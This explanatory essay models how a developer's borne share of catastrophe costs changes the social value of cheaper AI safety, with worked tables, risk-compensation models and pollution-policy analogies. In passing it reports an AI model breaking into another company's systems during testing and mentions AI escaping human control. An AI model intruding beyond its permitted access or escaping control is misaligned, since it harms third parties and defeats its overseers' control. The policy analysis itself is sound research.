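# How the developer's share of catastrophe costs changes the payoff from cheaper AI safety

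## What does it mean for an AI developer to bear only part of a catastrophe's cost?

Companies that build advanced AI systems spend part of their money, staff and computing power on making those systems safe. AI safety researchers try to reduce the resources this takes. They look for methods that make a system less likely to deceive its users, help a criminal or escape human control, while reducing its performance as little as possible. Economists and political scientists study what companies do once these better methods exist. That depends largely on who would pay for an accident. A company that expects to pay for all the damage its system could do has stronger reasons to be careful than one that expects other people to pay.

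The safety-performance tradeoff project is a model of competition between AI companies that Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe set out in a 2022 working paper. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive version from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, starts with a puzzle. Suppose safety researchers make a breakthrough that gets many AI systems, though not all, to act on human values with a fairly small loss in performance. They tell every relevant company and government how to build these safer systems. The puzzle is why, several years later, the systems in use are no less dangerous than the old ones.

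Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains that when a new method makes a system of a given capability safer, a company can either keep the same capability and enjoy the lower risk or build something more capable at roughly the old risk. A company with a rival close behind has reason to choose the second. But this doesn't explain what held the company back before the breakthrough. If it was fear of an accident, a safer method weakens that restraint. How much a company fears an accident depends on who would bear the loss.

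### Private risk and social risk

A catastrophe with probability p would cause *total harm* H to everyone, including the developer. The *borne share*, b, is the fraction of H that the responsible developer expects to suffer or pay for itself. *Social risk* is p × H, and the developer's *private risk* is p × b × H.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening and would cause $1 trillion in harm, of which the developer expects to bear 5 percent. The expected loss is $10 billion for society as a whole (the social risk) and $500 million for the developer (the private risk). A precaution that costs $2 billion and removes the danger altogether would then be worth the money for society but not for the developer. The two figures differ because of the *externality*, the part of a harm that falls on people other than the one whose choice caused it, which here is 95 percent of the total.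 More generally, Stafford and Trager (2022) write in *The IAEA Solution* that deploying a new technology often brings private benefits and broadly distributed risks.

A developer can lose everything and still bear only a small share of a catastrophe's cost. If a company worth $500 billion collapses in a catastrophe that costs $50 trillion, it bears 1 percent of the harm. This share, b, doesn't measure how much the company's managers care about other people. Managers who care a great deal may act as though b were larger than it is, but whether they do is an empirical question that shouldn't be settled by definition.

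Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its private risk in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its first public sale of shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that the prospectus lists catastrophe, job losses and rogue AI agents as possible costs to Anthropic but omits what its products could cost everyone else. A prospectus is meant to tell investors what they might lose, so the omission is poor evidence about Anthropic's intentions. The company is also a public benefit corporation, with a charter to balance shareholders' interests against the public's. In the terms above, the prospectus covers p × b × H, and Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document covering the rest, the risks to the public.

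Some evidence suggests that developers respond to the private cost. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), found that developers acted more readily on a risk when it threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users or the needs of clients. They hesitated over precautions that made the product less valuable or disrupted the schedule. These are product development risks rather than catastrophes such as pandemics, but a gap between private and social risk would produce the same pattern.

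### Cheaper safety and what companies do with it

*Cheaper safety* means that a developer gives up less money, compute, time or performance for a given reduction in risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a related term, the "safety tax", for the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values over an equivalent system that is not. Developers often give up time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first but leaves less for safety.

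*Risk compensation* is taking more risk because an activity has become safer, which offsets some or all of the improvement. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely made up for safer cars by driving more dangerously. Similarly, a new safety method might cut an AI system's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent if its capability stays fixed. If the developer responds by building a more capable system with an 8 percent risk, compensation offsets three of the five percentage points of improvement, rather than all five as in the puzzle.

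Even then, society may have gained something. The *payoff from cheaper safety* is the resulting fall in total social cost, meaning safety spending plus expected harm. If developers run the same risk as before but spend $1 billion less on safety, total social cost falls by $1 billion. A study that reports only the probability of catastrophe leaves out that saving.

With several developers, each one's best choice depends on what the others do. *Equilibrium risk* is the probability of catastrophe when every developer has made its best choice given the others' choices. Gan (2026) applies the standard test for equilibrium to competing AI labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The labs are in equilibrium at a given pace if no lab gains by changing its own pace while the others keep theirs.

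Suppose two companies compete for a contract worth $100 million, and each can finish its safety tests or skip them. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one skips, it is ready sooner and its chance is 80 percent. Assume for now that skipping costs the company nothing. Skipping then raises a company's chance from 50 to 80 percent if its rival tests, and from 20 to 50 percent if its rival skips. So both skip, and each has the same 50 percent chance it would have had if both had tested.

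### Where the harm lands

In the simplest case, all the harm stays with the developer. Suppose a company releases an unreliable coding assistant, and customers notice and cancel before it damages anything of theirs. The developer bears the whole cost, so b is 1 and private and social risk are equal. A developer can lose a lot this way. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic gets a large portion of its revenue through a small number of customers and distribution channels, and that the company told investors that losing even one big customer could hurt it.

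An accident at one company can also hurt every competitor. Suppose a model escapes from one company's test servers and does little damage, but frightens governments into banning further training everywhere. If three companies lose equal amounts and nobody else loses anything, the developer's share b is one third. Ortutay reports that Anthropic also described this risk in its filing, saying that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation of the whole industry, even if Anthropic's own models were not at fault.

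Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which a catastrophe harms every racer, including the one that caused it. Tan distinguishes this from the usual textbook externality, such as a factory that pollutes a river and harms people downstream who have no part in the business. When two players each lose the same amount, each counts only half of the total loss, so b is one half.

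Some catastrophes harm the world at large, such as when someone uses a model to engineer a pandemic, or when an AI system escapes human control and cannot be stopped. Nearly all of the harm then falls on people with no stake in the company, so b is close to zero even if the company is ruined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, adds that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. That makes sense, since victims who cannot tell which system hurt them do not know whom to seek compensation from.

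The costs of a real event usually fall on several of these groups at once. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, one of its models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face suffered the intrusion, and OpenAI risked its reputation. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* mentioned the episode while covering Anthropic, a competitor that had no part in it. Some value of b describes this mix of costs, but it would be hard to say what it is. An engineered pandemic could also spread its costs widely, by bankrupting the developer, closing the industry and killing people who had never used the model.

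### Harm to others and prizes taken from rivals

Harm to other people and competition for a prize are separate reasons why a developer's interests differ from society's. They are easy to confuse because both can make companies move faster than society would want.

In this version of the two-company contract example, a company that skips the tests has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that does $200 million of harm. It pays for all of that harm whether or not it wins the contract, so b is 1. Skipping has an expected cost of $20 million, but it still adds 30 percentage points to the company's chance of winning the $100 million contract, which is worth $30 million. Both companies therefore skip the tests, and each can expect $30 million. If both had tested, each could have expected $50 million.

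In this example, the company responsible for an accident bears all of the harm, so harm to outsiders can't explain why companies skip safety measures. The remaining reason is that each company improves its odds by worsening the other's, and neither counts the other's loss as a cost. Skipping safety measures would become unattractive only if a company expected to pay more than $300 million for a $200 million accident.

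In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to gain, so each lab bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality. A lab that pulls ahead also reduces the others' chances of winning without making the prize any larger, which he calls business stealing. If every lab arrived a month earlier, no lab's chance of winning would change. In a version of the model where each lab counts the full danger from its own research, it still counts the reward for a head start.

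The same separation is visible in the payoff that Jensen and colleagues give each developer. In their basic version it has three parts:

- the probability of no disaster, times the developer's chance of winning the prize
- minus the probability of disaster, times the developer's own disaster cost
- minus the developer's bill for compute

Developers compete in what economists call a *contest*, where the chance of winning a prize depends on speed or capability relative to rivals. Here, a developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the combined performance of all the developers. A government could raise the developer's cost from a disaster until it matched the total harm. This would give the developer more reason to invest in safety without changing how the prize is awarded.

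*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms deciding when to release, and divides the damage from early release into the loss that even a lone firm would cause by ignoring harm to others and the further loss from each firm trying to release before its rival. A tax equal to the harm addresses the first loss but cannot by itself eliminate the second. Tan sorts remedies along similar lines, with liability raising the cost of unsafe deployment and prize-sharing reducing the reward for deploying first.

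Competition can also make firms deploy too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may hold back too long, each hoping to learn from the other's experiments. They also find that competition can cause socially inefficient early deployment, even when firms maximising their joint profit would have the same incentives as society. Markets can also reward care directly. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe. When customers leave an unreliable product for a competitor's, the company that loses them may lose more from the failure than society does, because part of its loss is the competitor's gain.

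### The claim

The claim to be tested is that cheaper safety helps society most where private and social risk diverge, that is, where b is small. Modeling Cooperation similarly suggests that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, because such companies already operate at the *performance boundary* and so have no use for extra room to take risks. The performance boundary is the capability level beyond which a developer gains nothing by pushing further. A developer that expects the harm from its accidents to fall on other people seems likely to be such a company.

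The effect of a developer bearing only part of a catastrophe's cost is less clear than it looks. In a footnote to the same post, Modeling Cooperation list harm to others among the factors that make emerging technologies more susceptible to risk compensation, which seems to point the opposite way. A company that pays for its own safety measures but bears little of the harm has also probably left many worthwhile precautions untaken, so a lower price could lead it to adopt more of them. But it skipped those precautions because it had little to gain from them, so it may still skip them at a lower price.

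## When safety must be bought, how does the developer's share change the gain from cheaper safety?

A model with one developer and no rivals shows exactly when a lower price leads a developer to take precautions it had been skipping. In the model, the developer gets only the safety it pays for. The figures are illustrative round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates for a real company.

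### How much safety the developer buys

Suppose that a system causes a catastrophe with probability p0 if its developer spends nothing on safety. The developer can buy x units of safety at a price of c per unit, and each unit removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains:

p = p0 · e^(−x)

Since e is about 2.718, one unit leaves 37 percent of the original risk and two units leave 14 percent. Halving the risk takes about 0.69 units, whether it starts at 20 percent or 2 percent.

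The developer bears the fraction b of the total harm H. It therefore chooses x to make this sum as small as possible:

c · x + b · H · p

At any point, a little more safety costs c per unit and lowers the developer's expected loss by b · H · p per unit. The developer keeps buying while b · H · p is greater than c, and stops once the two are equal. It ends up with a risk of

p = c / (b · H)

and the expected harm to society, H · p, is then c/b.

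This expected harm doesn't depend on the damage a catastrophe would do, H, or the initial risk, p0. If a catastrophe would do twice as much damage, the developer halves its probability. If the system is more dangerous to begin with, the developer buys enough extra safety to reach the same final risk. But a developer whose share is b = 0.1 leaves ten times as much expected harm as one with b = 1.

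These formulas hold only if the developer buys some safety. Before the developer has bought any, a unit of safety is worth b · H · p0 to it. If that is no more than c, it buys nothing and the risk stays at p0. The developer therefore buys safety only if b is greater than c/(p0 · H).

Now let p0 be 20 percent and H be $5,000 billion, so that a system with no safety spending has an expected harm of $1,000 billion. Researchers then halve the price of a unit of safety from $10 billion to $5 billion. The threshold for buying any safety falls from b = 0.01 to b = 0.005. The effects of the lower price are as follows, with money in billions of dollars:

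| Borne share (b) | Catastrophe risk | Safety spending | Developer's gain | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% → 0.1% | 46.1 → 26.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| 0.1 | 2% → 1% | 23.0 → 15.0 | 13.0 | 58.0 |
| 0.01 | 20% → 10% | 0 → 3.5 | 1.5 | 496.5 |
| 0.004 | 20% → 20% | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 |

At b = 0.1, for example, the developer first spends $23.0 billion on safety and runs a 2 percent risk. That risk costs society $100 billion in expectation, of which the developer bears $10 billion. After the price falls, the developer spends $15.0 billion and runs a 1 percent risk, which costs society $50 billion in expectation, of which the developer bears $5 billion. The developer's total cost drops from $33.0 billion to $20.0 billion, and society's from $123.0 billion to $65.0 billion.

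Society's gain grows as the share falls because the developer halves its risk in each of the first three rows, and halving a large risk is worth more than halving a small one. The gain is largest at b = 0.01, the threshold above which the developer would buy safety at the old price. Below that it shrinks quickly, to $373 billion at b = 0.008, $166 billion at b = 0.006 and nothing at b = 0.005. So in this model cheaper safety helps most when private and social risk are far apart, but it stops helping if the gap is too wide.

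The developer's spending on safety is a poor guide to these effects. It falls in the first two rows and rises in the third, although the risk halves in all three. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds a similar pattern in a model of a country deciding how much of its income to spend on preventing extinction. The best policy is to spend 7.2 percent of GDP a year if a full year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the avoidable risk, 15.8 percent if it would remove 50 percent, and 12.5 percent if it would remove 80 percent. The remaining risk falls with each of these increases in effectiveness.

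### Who would pay for the research

As the developer's share b falls, the developer gains less from cheaper safety and society gains more. Suppose the research that halves the price would cost $20 billion. A developer with b = 1 would pay for it, since it gains $24.6 billion. A developer with b = 0.1 would not, although society would gain $58.0 billion. At b = 0.01, the developer would pay at most $1.5 billion for research worth $496.5 billion to society, or 0.3 percent of its value.

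This is the argument for governments and charities to fund safety research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that companies may invest too little in research that would reduce harm to third parties, such as the victims of AI-generated intimate images. But outside funding achieves little if the developer ignores the results, and at b = 0.004 it would change nothing even if a charity paid for the whole research programme.

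A developer that does pay for research may also be unable to keep all the benefits. For example, ten developers might operate in separate markets, each with b = 0.1 and its own separate risk. A method that halves the price of safety for all of them is worth $580 billion to society and $130 billion to the developers together. The developer that discovers it gains only $13 billion if it can't charge the others.

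*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such spillovers, together with large upfront costs, probably leave exploratory AI safety research undersupplied. It uses "exploratory" to mean work on new ways of building powerful AI rather than refinements of current methods. The argument is based on what economists know about basic research in general, and it doesn't measure how much AI safety research is missing. It applies less to refinements, which a company can more easily use in its own products.

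A related problem appears in supply chains. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. The provider's training helps every agency, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it can negotiate, so it may invest too little. The agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profits. The paper leaves out catastrophes and counts accidents only where they cost the agencies money through fines or lost reputation. Harm to outsiders would be another reason for the provider to underinvest.

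### Raising the share or lowering the price

Because the final risk is c/(b · H), it depends on the price and the share only through their ratio. At b = 0.1, doubling the share to 0.2 cuts the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, exactly as halving the price does. Society gains less from doubling the share, $43.1 billion rather than $58.0 billion, because the developer then has to buy the extra safety at the old price. (This ignores what the research cost.)

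Above the threshold, raising the developer's share and making safety cheaper are substitutes, so each makes the other less valuable. Doubling the share from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the social value of halving the price of safety from $58.0 billion to $36.5 billion. A government that expects to make developers pay for more of the harm they cause should therefore expect less benefit from making safety cheaper.

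Below the threshold this reverses. When the developer's share is b = 0.004, halving the price achieves nothing by itself. Raising the share to 0.01 at the old price also achieves nothing, because a unit of safety is then worth exactly what it costs the developer. Together, the two changes cut the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent and gain society $496.5 billion. A price cut alone could work, but only if the price fell below $4 billion, the value of a unit of safety to the developer at the original share.

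An outside funder would find it hard to tell in advance which of these cases applies, because a developer that buys no safety at $10 billion could have a share of 0.009 or 0.004. Halving the price would bring a very large gain if the share is 0.009 and none if it is 0.004.

### When cheaper safety does harm

Now suppose the developer can decline to build its system, and that the project is worth $25 billion, both to the developer and to society. With b = 0.1 and safety at its old price, building would cost the developer $33.0 billion in safety spending and expected losses, so it doesn't build. At the new price, its cost is $20.0 billion, so it builds the system and expects to make $5 billion. The cost to society is $65.0 billion, so cheaper safety leaves society $40 billion worse off.

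The result also holds for projects worth somewhat more or less than $25 billion. At b = 0.1, the lower price makes projects worth between $20.0 billion and $33.0 billion profitable. Each costs society $65.0 billion, so one worth $25 billion causes a net loss of $40 billion. Projects worth more than $33.0 billion would have gone ahead anyway, and society gains $58.0 billion on each because they are now safer and cheaper. Three new projects worth $25 billion each would therefore lose society $120 billion, slightly more than the $116 billion it would gain from two existing ones. At that value, new projects would have to outnumber existing ones by about three to two for cheaper safety to do harm overall.

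When the developer bears a larger share of catastrophe costs, most of the new projects are worth more than they cost society. At b = 0.5, the lower price of safety brings in projects worth between $28.0 billion and $49.1 billion. Each costs society $33.0 billion, so only those worth less than that do net harm.

When the developer bears the full cost of a catastrophe (b = 1) and has no rivals, it builds no project that makes society worse off. Its cost is the same as society's, so it builds only what is worth more than the safety spending and the expected harm together. It would not build a $40 billion project at the old price of safety, because the total cost would be $56.1 billion. At the new price the total cost is $31.5 billion, so the developer goes ahead and society gains $8.5 billion, even though the probability of catastrophe rises from zero to 0.1 percent. A developer in a race might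 still build too much at b = 1, because part of the prize it hopes to win would come from its rivals.

Raising the share discourages bad projects and makes the others safer. In the $25 billion example, a share of 0.3 would bring the developer's cost to $25.5 billion even at the new price, so the developer would not go ahead. Jones notes the "huge externalities" of what AI labs do and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. A $6 billion tax on the project would also deter the developer. But the tax would not make the projects that went ahead safer unless it depended on how safe the system was.

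### How much depends on the assumptions

The most doubtful assumption is that every unit of safety removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. This would be true if safety techniques failed independently, as Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time all fail together only once in ten billion cases. Each technique divides the risk by ten, just as each unit of safety in the model divides it by e. But if all ten fail in the same circumstances, the risk is still 10 percent and the last nine techniques add nothing. Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the failures are shared.

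Shared failures would leave some risk that no spending on existing techniques could remove. Jones's model has such a floor, set at half of the original risk in its baseline version. If half of the 20 percent risk in the example were unavoidable, halving the price of safety at b = 0.1 would cut the risk from 12 percent to 11. That is still one percentage point, and society's gain would fall only from $58.0 billion to $54.6 billion. At b = 0.01, the gain would disappear, because with half as much avoidable risk, a unit of safety would be worth half as much to the developer, which would buy none even at $5 billion. The largest gain, at b = 0.02, would be $246.5 billion, about half of what it was without the floor. Research that lowers the floor by finding a technique with different weaknesses might then be worth more than research that makes existing techniques cheaper.

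Returns might also diminish faster than the exponential formula implies. Tsoy assumes that the risk of everyday accidents falls as a power of the amount of safety training data, in line with scaling laws for AI models. If catastrophic risk is p0/(1 + x), a simple formula of this type, halving the price cuts the risk by 29 percent instead of 50 percent. Society then gains $53.6 billion at b = 1, $96.9 billion at b = 0.1, $290.8 billion at b = 0.01 and nothing at b = 0.004. The gain still rises as b falls and then drops to zero, but the differences are smaller. Whether catastrophic risks follow either formula is unknown.

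How much safety the developer buys also depends on its estimate of the risk. If it believes that p0 is 2 percent when the truth is 20 percent, it buys as little safety as if its share were a tenth of what it is. A developer with b = 0.1 would then behave like the one in the third row of the table and buy nothing at the old price. An error this large is plausible. Jones takes 1 percent as a baseline for the risk of extinction from AI, but also cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Better evidence about the danger could therefore have some of the same effect as a larger share.

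The model assumes a risk-neutral developer, which cares only about its average loss. A developer that especially dreads ruin will act as if its share were larger. If a developer with b = 0.1 treats each dollar of catastrophe losses as two, it acts as if b were 0.2, and society's gain from the lower price falls to $36.5 billion. A company that can't lose more than it owns can instead act as if its share were smaller.

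Finally, the gain from cheaper safety depends on the price falling for safety alone. Jensen and colleagues model developers that use computing power both to improve performance and to make systems safer. In some cases, a higher price for computing power makes the outcome safer because developers cut back on performance more than on safety. In those cases, cheaper computing power would make safety cheaper but increase the danger.

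### Cheaper pollution control

Economists have studied the same problem in pollution for decades. A factory that pollutes for free is like a developer with a share close to zero, and a better filter is like cheaper safety. In *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) conclude that markets underprovide clean technology for two reasons. Polluters don't pay for the damage they do, so they have little reason to use it, and some of the benefits of inventing it spill over to people other than the inventor. Inventors also take business from one another, which could in theory lead to too much research, but Jaffe and colleagues point to evidence that the spillovers are larger.

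The threshold also has a counterpart in research on pollution control. In *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments*, Requate (2005), a firm adopts a cleaner technology when it would save more on pollution control and pollution charges together than the technology costs to install. If pollution is free, the firm spends nothing on control with either technology, so it saves nothing by switching and won't pay any installation cost, however small. One difference is that cleaning up the first bit of pollution costs almost nothing in Requate's standard model, so even a tiny charge leads to a little cleaning. A developer whose first unit of safety costs $10 billion won't buy any if its share of catastrophe costs is too small.

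How a government makes polluters pay can also affect which technology they adopt. In 1989, Milliman and Prince compared how much a whole industry would save by switching to a cleaner technology under different policies. Requate reports that the savings were greatest when firms had to buy pollution permits at auction, smaller under taxes or subsidies, and smallest under free permits or fixed limits. Critics replied that an industry's total savings differ from one firm's incentive to switch. When other firms adopt the technology, they need fewer permits and the permit price falls, so a firm that hasn't switched benefits too.

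Better pollution control can make society worse off. In *Incentives to Adopt New Technologies Under Different Pollution-Control Policies*, Requate studied what happens if a government sets the right tax for an old technology and leaves it unchanged when a cleaner one arrives. Under almost any tax, either all firms adopt the new technology or none do, even when it would be best for only some to adopt it. Firms can then invest so much in the new technology that total welfare falls. The $25 billion project causes harm in a different way, but it also combines better technology with the wrong charge for harm. Requate also found that total pollution can rise under the best possible policy if the cleaner technology makes it worthwhile to produce much more. Society still gains in that case, as it does from the $40 billion project at b = 1.

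Environmental economists mostly want governments both to charge for pollution and to support research. A commentary in Grist, an environmental magazine, gives the rule that two market failures require two policies, and cites studies in which a carbon price combined with research funding was more cost-effective than either alone. Two policies can be substitutes and still work better together. In the example at b = 0.1, raising the developer's share to 1 gains society $67.0 billion, and halving the price of safety gains it $58.0 billion. Doing both gains $91.5 billion, which is less than the two gains combined but more than either alone.

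Jaffe and colleagues think that if a government won't charge for the harm, supporting technology can still be worthwhile as a second-best policy, provided the benefits exceed the costs, though they warn that it can be an expensive substitute. Subsidies for adopting clean equipment also give firms no reason to use their polluting equipment less. The same weakness allows the $25 billion project to go ahead.

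Some evidence also suggests that firms pass up improvements even when they would keep the savings. Jaffe and colleagues describe a US government programme in which university engineers gave small and medium-sized companies free energy audits and recommended projects that looked worth doing. The companies carried out about half of them. Lack of information can't have been the only obstacle, and Jaffe and colleagues suggest that the companies also wanted higher returns than the projects offered. A developer with similar habits would not buy safety until it became cheaper than the threshold implies.

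## What happens when the developer can turn safer methods into more capability?

So far the developer has chosen how much safety to buy for a fixed system. It can also respond to a safer method by building a more powerful system or releasing its current one to more people. *Notes on risk compensation*, by the economist Philip Trammell, isolates this response in a model with a single developer that buys no safety. People outside the company do the safety work and give it away, and the developer then decides how far to push capability.

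### A developer that chooses only capability

Let S be the amount of safety work and C the system's capability, which covers both how powerful the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. The chance that the system causes no catastrophe, which Trammell calls survival, is

e^(−C/S)

With S = 5, for example, the chance of survival is 82 percent at C = 1 and 45 percent at C = 4.

The developer's payoff is zero after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise. Here k is the difference, for the developer, between life without AI and a catastrophe. In other words, it is what the developer would lose in a catastrophe on top of its gains from AI. The developer's expected payoff is therefore

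(C + k) · e^(−C/S)

An extra unit of capability raises C + k by the proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by the proportion 1/S. The developer adds capability until the two are equal, which gives

C = S − k

and a chance of survival of

e^(−1 + k/S)

If S is no greater than k, no amount of capability is worth the risk. The developer builds nothing and survival is certain.

When k is zero, the chance of survival is e^(−1), or 37 percent, however much safety work outsiders do, because the developer uses all of that work to build more capable systems. When k is positive, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. With k = 1, raising S from 2 to 4 raises capability from 1 to 3 and lowers the chance of survival from 61 to 47 percent. Raising S improves the chance of survival only if k is negative, which would mean that the developer considers life without AI worse than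 the catastrophe.

This happens because safety work lowers the risk of a given level of capability. Doubling safety work lets the developer double capability, C, at the same risk. But the developer wants to double C + k, and since k is fixed, C has to more than double.

The result doesn't depend on the exact formula, and also holds if the chance of survival is S/(C + S). One reader objected that some useful AI surely poses no threat of catastrophe, whereas any capability carries some risk in the formula. Trammell replied that C can be measured from the highest harmless level of capability. He also tried a formula in which the first steps beyond that level carry almost no risk. With k = 0, the chance of survival was then two thirds, again regardless of S.

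### A limit on useful capability

In this first version, the developer always wants more capability if it can have it safely. Trammell considers that unrealistic, since capability costs money and eventually stops being worth it even when safety is no concern. He therefore adds an upper bound on C, which plays the same role as the performance boundary. The developer reaches the bound when S equals the bound plus k. Any safety work beyond that point reduces the risk, because the developer has no use for more capability.

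With a bound of 4, the model gives these results:

| Safety work (S) | Capability, k = 1 | Survival, k = 1 | Capability, k = 6 | Survival, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 45% | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 4 | 61% | 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 4 | 67% | 4 | 67% |
| 20 | 4 | 82% | 4 | 82% |

Raising S from 5 to 10 lifts the chance of survival from 45 to 67 percent when k is 1, because that developer is already at the bound. When k is 6, the same improvement lowers the chance from 100 to 67 percent, because the developer now deploys a system it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. The developer with more to lose is never the more dangerous of the two at a given level of safety work, but it was holding back more before the improvement.

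In both cases, the chance of survival first falls and then rises as safety work accumulates. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, since passengers gain little from reckless flying.

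The developer's beliefs about safety also matter. Suppose the developer with k = 6 thinks outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they really have. At S = 5 it would already deploy at full capability, and the true chance of survival would be 45 percent instead of 100. Raising S to 10 would then help as much as it does when k is 1. Overconfidence makes this developer far more dangerous, but it also leaves less caution for further safety work to reduce.

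### What society gains or loses

Reading k as the harm that the developer bears, b × H, is an interpretation. Trammell defines k by how the people at the lab value the outcomes, so it can include their concern for others, which b × H leaves out. In his model, even a developer with k = 0 loses its gains from AI in a catastrophe.

On this reading, suppose that a catastrophe would cost everyone together 10 units on top of the lost gains from AI. Developers with k = 1, 6 and 10 then have borne shares of 0.1, 0.6 and 1. If society values capability as much as the developer does, its expected welfare is (C + 10) · e^(−C/S). With the same bound of 4, this comes to:

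| Borne share (b) | S = 5 | S = 10 | S = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 0.6 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |

Welfare can rise even when the chance of survival falls. When the developer bears all the harm, raising S from 10 to 20 cuts survival from 100 to 82 percent, but society still gains 1.5 units because the benefits of AI outweigh the extra risk. At b = 0.6, raising S from 5 to 10 leaves society 0.6 units worse off. The developer goes ahead because it ignores four of the ten units of harm. Society gains only if S rises from 5 to about 12 or more.

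Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, prove a more general version of this point. In their model, each person chooses how much care to take, and one person's carelessness can hurt others. When carelessness hurts only the careless person, better safety technology always leaves people better off, even if they respond by taking less care. When it also hurts others, people can reduce their care so much that everyone ends up worse off.

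Modeling Cooperation suggests that harm to others can make risk compensation more worrying, and the model above helps explain how. If we add harm to outsiders while holding k fixed, the developer builds the same amount of extra capability, but that extra capability is worse for society.

Hoy and Polborn also point out that some technologies make people more careful. Antilock brakes may strengthen the reason to drive attentively, because an attentive driver gets more use out of better brakes, whereas seat belts weaken it by making crashes less severe. An AI safety method could similarly make a developer's other precautions more effective and so lead it to take more of them. This can't happen in Trammell's model, because the developer's only precaution is holding back capability.

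### Are developers holding back?

Safety work backfires in the model only if fear of a catastrophe keeps developers well below the capability they would otherwise choose. One reader of Trammell's post doubted that fear has this effect. The world might carry on at nearly full speed until it "gets death or glory". In that case, developers have no restraint to give up, and safety work helps. Trammell agreed that developers were not showing much restraint at the time of writing, but he expected this to change if they could build systems that offered enormous benefits but carried large risks.

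Since then, at least one developer has held back a model until it had better safeguards. Anthropic at first gave only a handful of organisations access to its Mythos-class models, and said that wider access would depend on building sufficient safeguards. Less than three months later, it released a public version, Claude Fable 5 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Fable 5 hands certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in its announcement that without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's abilities in areas like cybersecurity to cause serious damage.

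In Trammell's terms, the safeguards raised S, and Anthropic responded by raising C through wider deployment. The effect on total risk is unclear, since each user could do less harm but far more people had access. The public also gained access to a better model. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic was below its performance boundary, but we can't tell from it whether the company feared for itself or for other people. Anthropic may loosen its restraint further. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to divert fewer harmless requests over time.

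### Small improvements and large ones

The safety-performance tradeoff project finds a similar pattern among competing companies. Safety improvements reliably reduce risk when companies operate at the performance boundary. But according to Modeling Cooperation, when companies are more cautious and operate far below the boundary, small improvements may not reduce risk at all because the companies use them to build more capable systems. Risk starts to fall only once safety is cheap enough for companies to reach the boundary.

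Modeling Cooperation's model treats the boundary as fixed, but the project notes that safety research may help researchers develop technologies that push it outward. Companies at the boundary would then take some extra risk too, though probably less than companies that start far below it. In the model, a safety improvement raises total risk above its original level only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers such an increase highly unlikely in practice. With Trammell's single developer, total risk can rise without such a formula, because the developer can go from building nothing to deploying a dangerous system.

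*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds a related effect among states racing to deploy risky technologies, such as military uses of AI. If the states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer reduces the danger less than expected, or even increases it.

Suppose a state can deploy a cautious version of a weapon with a 5 percent chance of disaster or a more powerful version with a 20 percent chance. It would accept up to 10 extra percentage points of risk for the powerful version, but the gap is 15, so it deploys the cautious one. Research then cuts the powerful version's risk to 12 percent. The state switches, and the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 12 percent. A state more desperate to win might have accepted 20 extra points and deployed the powerful version from the start. For that state, the same research would cut the chance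 of disaster from 20 to 12 percent.

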